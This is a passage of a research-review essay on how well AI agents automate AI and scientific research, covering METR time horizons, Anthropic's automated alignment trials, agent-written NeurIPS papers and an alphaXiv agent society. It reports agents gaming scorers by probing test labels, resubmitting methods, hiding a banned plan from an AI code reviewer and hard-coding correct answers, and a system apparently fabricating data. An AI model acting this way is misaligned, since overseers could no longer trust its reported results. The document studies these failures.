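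Under the original rules, nobody could record a time above eight hours. Adding longer tasks is expensive, because paying several experts to spend a month each on one task would cost far more than most evaluations. In November 2026 METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so the accuracy of a horizon based on them depends on how well METR estimates. People often misjudge how long their own projects will take.

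METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests with automatic scoring leave out this kind of work. The result on designing evaluations would be more informative with a human baseline, since most first drafts by human researchers might not be useful either.

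### From set tasks to a researcher's job

Good results on set tasks can make AI look closer to replacing researchers than it is. Witkin lists several differences that METR had itself pointed out between its original tasks and real work. A computer could score every task, so each needed a clear answer in a fixed format. The AI never had to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few tasks required it to conserve a limited resource, and few carried a penalty for mistakes. In a laboratory, an agent might have to share a computer cluster with ten other projects, and a careless command could destroy a week of somebody else's results.

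Automatic scoring also tends to skew benchmarks toward the work that AI does best, because testers prefer tasks that a computer can check and AI companies find those tasks the easiest to train for. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model of AI progress, in which AI may improve at AI R&D benchmarks without improving at a broad range of valuable work.

OpenAI's figures on its own research suggest how large the gap might be. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, the share of tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, a curve like METR's gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October. The October figure is less than a sixth of the minimum horizon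 METR gave Mythos Preview months earlier, although different companies made the models.

On this rough calculation, OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, especially at its 80% end, but the result fits Naam's claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that reliable performance on real work is growing much more slowly than in forecasts based on benchmarks. He puts the benchmark-based 80% horizon at 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google.

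These ratios probably exaggerate how wrong the benchmarks are. Naam compares company data partly with extrapolations rather than with horizons that METR has measured. OpenAI's task lengths are also estimates, and, as with its intern figures, the tasks may have become harder over time. Still, even a fivefold or tenfold gap would matter a great deal to anyone inferring from a 16-hour horizon that AI could take over two-day research tasks. Witkin's conclusion that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about replacing workers goes too far, because success on OpenAI's real tasks also falls as tasks get longer and has risen quickly over time.

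The kind of work seems to matter as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The last figure is surprisingly low, since AI systems usually do best at coding on benchmarks. This kind of code has to work with a lot of existing software, so a function that is correct on its own may still break something elsewhere.

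Set tasks can also make AI look further from replacing researchers than it is, most often because of small budgets. METR's speedrun test has a $10,000 limit, whereas in October the OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of AI a day at list prices. An agent with one run and a basic scaffold may do much worse than the same agent with a company's internal tools, its records of failed experiments and permission to run a hundred copies. Flawed tests can also lower scores. Anthropic notes that models often fall short of 100% on difficult benchmarks because some questions are ambiguous or impossible.

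Most of these tests also make the AI work alone. A person who knew when to use an agent and when to take over should in theory do better than either alone, though METR has sometimes found that people with AI did worse than people without it.

For most research jobs, the tests at present probably overstate what AI can do more than they understate it, because bigger budgets and better scaffolds wouldn't much help an agent that can't identify which result to aim for. For narrow work with a clear score, such as making untuned code faster, the tests may be about right or even understate AI's ability.

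A company could reduce both errors by testing agents on work it has already finished. It could take fifty tasks for which it recorded how long the researcher worked, restore the code and data to how they were when the researcher started, and give an agent as much money as the company would spend in practice. Colleagues could then grade the agent's result and the researcher's without knowing which was which. The main difficulty would be keeping the researchers' solutions out of the agent's training data and the files it could search.

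## Giving AI systems whole research projects

A set task comes with an aim and a scoring rule. In a whole project, the researcher also has to work out what would count as evidence, choose the experiments, drop the ideas that fail and decide when the work is finished. Several teams have given AI agents whole projects, and the agents did very well in some and badly in others, even when they used the same model.

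### A weak model teaching a strong one

In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial on a problem from AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, so researchers study a small version of the problem in which a weak AI model labels the training examples for a stronger one and gets some of them wrong. They try to train the strong model on these flawed labels so that it does as well as it would have with correct ones.

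Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that brought the strong model to 75% would have a PGR of 0.75. In the main test, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

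Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, including the computing power for experiments.

People chose the problem, built the datasets and wrote the scoring rule. They also started each agent in a different broad direction. This helped a lot, because agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches and ended with a lower score. Within those limits, the agents designed every experiment themselves, according to Anthropic.

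If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, their time would have cost $16,800, so the agents got a much better result for roughly the same money. This nearly meets the equal-cost test. But the researchers were tuning old methods to provide a baseline, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Researchers trying to get the best result they could might have done much better than 0.23.

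The agents' 0.97 may also be too high. They could submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, and they exploited this. They trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. They also worked out the correct labels for some test questions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a set of maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, which let them ignore the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks.

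Wen and colleagues therefore kept the maths and coding problems out of the main contest and used them to check whether two of the agents' ideas worked elsewhere. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked on maths but failed on coding.

They also used Anthropic's production training system to try one idea, which had earlier scored a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the margin of error. The method depends on the strong model having fairly clear preferences between two answers, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they could have drawn out clearer preferences, since they had tried only one way of asking. A single failed attempt is weak evidence about the other methods. But the score had measured success on small models and particular datasets, and Anthropic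 would mainly want methods that work on its own models.

### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents ten problems instead of one. Each was a way models misbehave, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small model. An attempt took about half an hour of training on a single chip.

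For each failure, the agents' score combined results from three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured a method's improvement over the untrained model as a share of the improvement needed for a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a high score by improving results on the easy benchmarks and neglecting a hard one. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

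The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. On all ten failures, the agents' leading method also improved the score on this benchmark. The methods that the researchers chose for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly reduced misbehaviour in long automated conversations designed to provoke it. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

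Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In a few, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI system that reviewed its code. The researchers excluded all the cheating they detected.

For comparison, 28 researchers who had each written a paper on at least one of the failures spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The research team implemented each idea in code and scored it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, which took the agents a little over six hours on average.

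The people never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them. For this reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents also made far more attempts, with about 150 scored methods for each failure, while the researchers had about four ideas. If the two groups' ideas were equally good, so that any of the 154 was as likely as any other to be the best, the agents would have the best method on a given failure 97% of the time, and on all seven about 82% of the time. We should therefore expect the agents to win on all seven even if their typical idea is no better than a researcher's. This calculation is rough, since the agents' later methods built on their earlier ones.

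Being able to make 150 attempts is still an advantage. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each costs about $960, not counting the chips they used. A researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours costs $1,200.

Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that began without one. In the April result, assigned directions helped. The results differ perhaps because the later agents used a newer model and started from a thorough survey of the literature. On sycophancy, the agents' scores kept rising even though 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique. For failures like this, most of the work may be adjusting methods that people have already invented.

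Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents could improve a commercial model, which the April method had failed to do. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The result is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the early version's score on that same audit, and the researchers did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

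### Two papers that the original authors rejected

Anthropic describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging", and Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions without a ready-made score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

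The agents ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as in the August trial. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing power, and had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers also wrote the questions, helped set the budgets and graded the results on a conference review form.

One project was to find out whether researchers could break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by editing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was to build an alarm that would warn when a model that makes predictions from tables of data had become less accurate because the new data differed from the old.

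The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 ("reject") and the alarm paper scored 1 ("strong reject").

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected to how the agent had chosen and measured the traits. It had picked five by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose", and its findings did not extend to a larger set of ten. To measure a trait, it mainly counted how many of the model's words were on a list typical of that trait. But it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so a high count might mean only that the model had picked up the vocabulary. Africa also thought the training texts were few and poorly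 justified, which probably explained why the agent had failed to produce the harmful behaviour it wanted to study.

Even if the measurements had been sound, the paper would have contributed little. In a fair comparison, editing the weights controlled the model no better than an existing method that adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs. Africa wanted an example of something useful that only the new method could do, and the paper had none.

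The alarm paper contained a basic reasoning error. The agent's task was to find an alarm that used information from inside the model. It tried a few internal signals, found that none worked well, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He had found in his own research that those signals don't work, but their failure is little evidence about signals the agent never tried.

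The agent then proposed an alarm that used only the model's outputs. Nguyen thought this alarm was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another. It beat two established alarms on artificial data, but the paper did not repeat that comparison on real data, where the new alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1. The agent had also written its own version of one of the established alarms, although the original code was public, so beating that one may not mean much.

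Both papers were hard to read and longer than the conference allowed, so NeurIPS would have turned them away without a review.

The agents had started well. Both reviewers noticed that the early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. But the agents gave up on the ambitious hypotheses after small, quick tests. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and didn't try a fundamentally different one in the remaining days. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

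An AI reviewer that read the agents' drafts never recommended acceptance, and AI reviews raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. They did report their negative results honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to fake or hide results, and Nguyen praised the alarm paper for being open about its limitations.

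Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and already had their own solutions in mind. Some of the team that ran the trial are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, as they acknowledge, but a circular measurement is a flaw regardless of who identifies it. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw most of the same failures. That agent did find data that had changed naturally, but it spent all $3,000 of its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly.

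A larger weakness is that no human researcher attempted the same project under the same conditions. The original authors had worked on it for months. A good researcher with six days might also write a paper that those authors would reject, though she probably wouldn't stop exploring after five hours with most of her budget left. The trial is good evidence that these agents could not produce conference-level research in a week, but weaker evidence of how far they trail human researchers. More capable models have come out since.

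### When reviewers don't know the author is AI

Other developers have sent AI-written papers to reviewers who didn't know where the papers came from. The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, proposes its own ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In 2025 Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Workshops are small meetings held alongside a conference, and they usually accept less finished work than the conference does.

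Later systems have had more success. Kirgis and colleagues report that a paper from Zochi, a system built by the company Intology, got into the main programme of a language research conference, though people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute. Reviewers accepted three of its four papers, which had varying degrees of human involvement.

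Acceptance means that knowledgeable reviewers found a paper plausible and interesting, but reviewers rarely rerun experiments, so it doesn't show that the experiments took place as described. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tested an updated version of The AI Scientist on data to which his team had deliberately added errors. The system reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%, which the errors made impossible. According to Undark, it seems to have made up its own data and reported using the original data. A reviewer who saw only the finished paper could easily have missed this, so Shah wants journals and conferences to inspect the system's logs and code as well.

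Luck also plays a large part in whether a paper is accepted. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer that can produce many papers cheaply can take advantage of this. If each paper has an independent 20% chance of acceptance, a developer that submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana's result is more informative than a single announced success because we know there were three submissions, but three papers are too few to estimate reliably how often the system produces good work.

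### Proofs and yeast

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a finished proof completely. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions found by an internal version of its Astra model. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten problems had been unsolved for at least a decade. People worked with the model to turn its arguments into 249 pages of manuscripts. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. The Lean files did not contain "sorry", the word that marks a missing step.

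Lean guarantees that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the file. A mathematician still has to confirm that those definitions express the original problem and judge whether the result is important, but reading a precise statement of a theorem takes far less time than checking a long proof. In February, an OpenAI model attempted ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

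OpenAI says that finding the ten August solutions cost roughly $2,000, apparently in total, though Willison (2026) reads the figure as the cost of each. Either would be small compared with a mathematician's salary, but Willison also points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how many other problems the model failed to solve. If, for example, it solved one in every hundred problems it tried, at $200 an attempt, each solution would cost $20,000. That is still cheap, but somebody who needed the answer to one particular problem would have only a 1% chance of getting it.

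In laboratory science, the check is an experiment. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast. It searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns and combined them with chemical measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. The researchers selected hypotheses about five amino acids. A language model then designed experiments to test them, and robots grew the yeast under chemical stress and measured the results. One finding was that a substance called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid.

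Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an 'AI scientist'* (2026) describes the human input as minimal, but people set the limits of the research and did some of the physical work. Growth measurements are a more objective test than a reviewer's opinion, but they are slower and less conclusive than a computer's check of a proof. If a laboratory tests a hundred false hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of looking true by accident, it will seem to make about five discoveries. An effect can also be real but not worth knowing about.

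### How much a clear score explains

The agents did best where a computer could score their work. The four trials in the table are the most useful for testing whether that explains the difference.

| Trial | Who chose the question | What scored the result | Cost of the AI's work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher, strong student | Anthropic's researchers | Automatic test | About $18,000 | 97% of the gap closed, against 23% for two people; one method failed on a production model |
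| Ten alignment failures | Anthropic's researchers | Public benchmarks, a hidden benchmark and automated audits | Up to about $960 per failure, without chips | Beat untested human ideas on seven failures out of seven |
| Two NeurIPS questions | Authors of the original papers | The same authors | Under $1,500 per paper, without chips | Both rejected |
| Ten mathematical problems | OpenAI | Lean | About $2,000, apparently in total | Ten verified proofs; number of failures undisclosed |

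The best evidence for the idea comes from comparing the ten alignment failures with the two NeurIPS questions. Opus 4.8 did the work in both trials, so a difference in the model can't explain why one went so much better.

Simple arithmetic shows why cheap checking helps AI so much. In the August trial, an attempt cost about $6.40 in model use ($960 divided by 150). Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts succeed, while a researcher succeeds with 20% of her ideas and each idea costs $1,200 (both success rates are invented). The cost per success is the cost of making and checking one attempt, divided by the chance that it works.

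| | AI agent | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $6.40 | $1,200 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 20% |
| Cost per success if checking is free | $640 | $6,000 |
| Cost per success if an expert needs two days ($2,400) to check each attempt | About $241,000 | $18,000 |

If checking is free, the agent costs about a ninth as much as the researcher, even though 99% of its attempts fail. If an expert has to check every attempt, the agent costs about 13 times as much as the researcher, and it would need to succeed about 13% of the time to match the researcher's cost. A small change in how easily people can check the work may therefore matter more than a large change in the AI's running cost.

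But agents can fail even when the score is clear. METR's agents fell behind people on the NanoGPT speedrun, probably because few easy gains remained, although the speedrun has one of the clearest scores in AI research. A score can also fail to measure what the researchers want, as the failure on Anthropic's production model suggests.

The mathematics results also complicate the idea. OpenAI's model wrote the Lean versions after finding its arguments, so Lean let people trust the ten solutions but may not have helped the model find them. An agent that is training a model can see the model's score rise from 0.4 to 0.5 and continue in the same direction. A partial proof has no such score, so Astra probably needed some ability to tell which lines of argument were promising.

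People also did a lot of the research when they built the scores. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making their tests hard to exploit, and Chen and colleagues validated every benchmark before using it. The agents in the NeurIPS trial had to decide what to measure, which was one of the things they did worst. The alarm project could have had a clear score based on how reliably the alarm sounded when a model's accuracy fell. But the agent tested its alarm mainly on artificial data, so its score was a poor guide to real use.

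Other differences between the trials may have contributed. In the August trial, each attempt began in a fresh session with notes on what the agent had already tried, while the NeurIPS agents worked for days on one project and gradually lost track of their instructions. Chen and colleagues also asked only for a method that worked, which could be an old technique with better settings, whereas a conference paper has to contribute something new.

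Researchers could separate these explanations by swapping the conditions. They could collect real datasets, hide some of them, and let agents work on the alarm paper's question again with an automatic score. Another group of agents could try to reduce sycophancy without any benchmarks and write a paper for experts to judge. If the alarm project succeeded and the sycophancy project failed, the score would be the main explanation. On present evidence, I suspect the score accounts for much of the difference, largely because it means someone other than the agents has already decided what counts as progress.

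AI reviewers might eventually be a cheap way to check work that has no automatic score. In the NeurIPS trial, they found many of the same faults as the experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Kirgis and colleagues could test whether the same AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad by giving them both strong and weak papers written by people.

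Without an easy way to check results, bad research may also be harder to notice than it was in that trial. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems detect, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Africa and Nguyen could see what was wrong with the agents' papers because they had spent months on the same questions. A laboratory that gives an agent a new question usually has nobody who has already done that work.

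## Choosing research problems and judging results

In the trials where AI did best, people had already chosen the problem and decided what would count as progress. Anthropic still lists choosing problems, recognising dead ends and deciding which results to trust as things people do better than its models. These decisions all require research taste, which *TastyBench toward measuring research taste in LLM* describes as the judgement researchers use in open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer.

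### The parts of research taste

TastyBench distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a research problem, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. A researcher uses strategic taste when she decides to study why chatbots give in to users' mistaken beliefs. She uses tactical taste when she decides whether to examine the training data or the model itself, and whether to give up after two failed experiments. Deciding which results to trust is another skill, since someone with excellent ideas can still fool herself about how well they worked.

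*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) makes a different distinction, between judging ideas and proposing them. An AI might be good at one and bad at the other.

These decisions take up little of the working week. Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Six emphasised planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this was quick compared with coding and debugging, which remained a core part of their work even as they became more senior. A measure of automation weighted by hours would therefore give these decisions very little weight.

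Taste in choosing experiments matters more than the hours spent on it suggest, because it affects how much a laboratory learns from its computing power. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power to run 100 large experiments a year. If one in ten of the experiments a good researcher chooses is useful, she gets ten useful results. An AI with a success rate of one in fifty gets two, however quickly it writes the code.

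### What happened when researchers tried AI's ideas

In an early comparison, experts rated AI's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas were as good as they looked. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each about language processing, 19 from human experts and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Reviewers then scored the projects from 1 to 10 without knowing whose ideas they were.

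| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, the difference in final scores could be due to chance. So the study is weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse, and much better evidence that experts had overrated them.

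Most of the correlations between scores before and after the work were weak. Among AI's ideas, the ones that experts had rated most exciting even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. This is a problem for any study that rates untested ideas, as most newer studies do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also more than two years old, so its ideas may be a poor guide to what current models would propose.

### Comparing AI's proposals with what people did next

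*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI would propose the research that people went on to do. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the literature in four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers from 2026. Human researchers often have similar ideas independently, so the study also measured how much the 2026 papers overlapped with each other. On average, the AI proposals overlapped with the papers only 18% as much as the papers overlapped with each other.

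Some AI models matched human researchers' choice of problem more often than their choice of approach. When assigned topics in automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached about 18% of the human level on problems and 10% on approaches. For example, one human paper addressed a type of model that wastes time fetching parts of itself from memory. The researchers retrained the model to reuse parts it had fetched recently. An AI proposal for the same problem kept the model unchanged and added a system to predict which parts it would need next.

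It is hard to tell whether a proposal that differs from what people did is worse, because matching them isn't the same as having good ideas. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model tested, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, but the reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness and contribution.

The reviewers did expect AI's proposals to succeed less often, giving them an average of 50 out of 100, compared with 71 for the human papers. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest, at 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions rather than opportunities people had overlooked. That may be right, but the reviewers correctly guessed 86% of the time that a proposal came from AI, and they may have given AI's proposals lower scores for that reason.

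The human papers also had a large advantage, because researchers abandon many ideas within a week and publish only from those that remain. The AI proposals were first attempts by mostly small or cheap models, each limited to 20 steps. A fairer test would give researchers the same literature and ask for their first ideas too.

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 AI systems propose hypotheses about questions from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 of the papers' authors rated the hypotheses. Every system proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect or relationship, less often than people did. Bao and colleagues suspect this is because scientists seldom publish null results, so few appear in the models' training data.

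The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, which they considered less novel but more likely to be true. Scientists in this kind of survey might therefore underrate an AI's idea that was better than the author's but unfamiliar.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested Claude models on the smaller decision of what to do next in the middle of an investigation. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher's next step sent the session off course for a while. It then showed several Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next.

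Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher or the AI had suggested the better step. It chose the AI's suggestion 51% of the time when the AI was Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time when it was Mythos Preview in April 2026.

A score above 50% doesn't mean the AI had better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic looked only at moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 lead to detours. An AI with a score of 64% would improve on 64 of those 100. But if it also made a worse choice in a tenth of the other 900 cases, following its advice would fix 64 mistakes and add 90 new ones. The study has no data on decisions like those 900. Anthropic itself says that this isn't a like-for-like comparison.

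The use of an AI judge makes the result even harder to interpret. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge compared a researcher's step, whose problems were known, with a suggestion whose problems it had to predict. Experts had overrated AI's ideas in a similar situation. The judge might also favour suggestions from a model similar to itself, or mark down a researcher's sensible step for a failure nobody could have foreseen.

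The comparison between the two models is fairer because both were tested on the same moments. But with 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. Anthropic could learn more by choosing moments at random and having agents carry out both steps on copies of the project.

Knowing when to stop is probably the hardest of these decisions to test, because a researcher who gives up rarely finds out what she missed. In the NeurIPS trial, agents abandoned ambitious hypotheses after small, quick tests. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* reports that agents built on 2025 models had the opposite fault and declared success despite obvious failures. Telling agents to be more persistent would help with the first fault but might worsen the second.

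### Judging other people's proposals

It is easier to test whether an AI can choose between two proposals, because researchers can make the same choice. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score proposals written by Claude, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then score the proposals again. *TASTE* uses 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was confident and scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. It estimates that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing.

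Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it.

Before the discussions, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. The 77% figure therefore applies to unusually clear cases, and for many ordinary proposals there may be no agreed answer for an AI to match. TastyBench tried to avoid relying on opinion by asking models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. All the models it tested in 2025 were bad at this, but TastyBench also describes citation speed as a flawed measure of a paper's worth.

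Many studies use AI judges to save money, so AI's ability to judge research also affects the evidence about its other abilities. Bao and colleagues compared three such judges with the scientists' own ratings. The correlation did not exceed 0.35 on any measure, partly because the judges gave most ideas similar, fairly good marks. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which collected more than 6,000 comparisons by experts, also found that AI judges disagreed with the experts, especially about whether an idea was feasible.

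AI judges may also reward articles for claiming to be novel, whether or not they are. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) examined 99,245 articles submitted to Britain's national research assessment and found that ChatGPT gave higher scores to those whose abstracts contained phrases claiming novelty. The phrases may not have caused the higher scores, since those articles may really have been more original. But if they did, an AI author could raise its scores by adding such phrases.

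### A society of 936 agents

The broadest test of agents choosing and judging research took place on alphaXiv, a website for sharing and discussing research papers, from August 19 to November 12, 2026. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv led the study, *A Society of AI Scientists*. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it in detail. Thirty-five laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded their own journal.

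People chose the general topics and set the budgets, but they weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. According to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, the laboratories reported their own level of involvement, nobody has fully verified those reports, and the study has not yet been peer-reviewed.

Two Gemini models scored 202 of the agents' papers and a matched set of human preprints without seeing who had written them. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives the average scores out of 10.

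| | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims that fit the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The small gaps in novelty and significance are weak evidence because AI judges are unreliable at rating both. Maier reports that 21 other AI judging set-ups in the experiment all failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled.

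A second comparison, on continual learning (getting a model to learn new things without forgetting old ones), is more informative about novelty. It covered 125 of the agents' papers and 166 that people had published at major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, and 76% proposed a solution that beat the best existing one. For the agents' papers, the figures were 20% and 11%.

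Conferences select papers partly for novelty, and nobody had selected the agents' papers this way, but selection can't explain the whole difference. If a conference had accepted only the most novel fifth of the agents' papers, all of them would have introduced something new. But even if that fifth had included every paper with a winning solution, only 55% would have had one (11 divided by 20), well below 76%.

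The agents tended to choose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. When they could see each other's scores, they converged on whichever idea scored best early, much as Anthropic's agents did when nobody assigned them different directions. Adding more agents may therefore do little to widen a search unless someone assigns them different ideas.

The agents were much better at checking results, at least when they looked at the code. An agent editing the journal found serious faults in three submissions within 15 minutes, including a program that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their objections were almost no help in telling faulty drafts from corrected ones. When a guest editor turned referees' criticisms into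 programs and ran them on the data, 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned the study's main conclusion.

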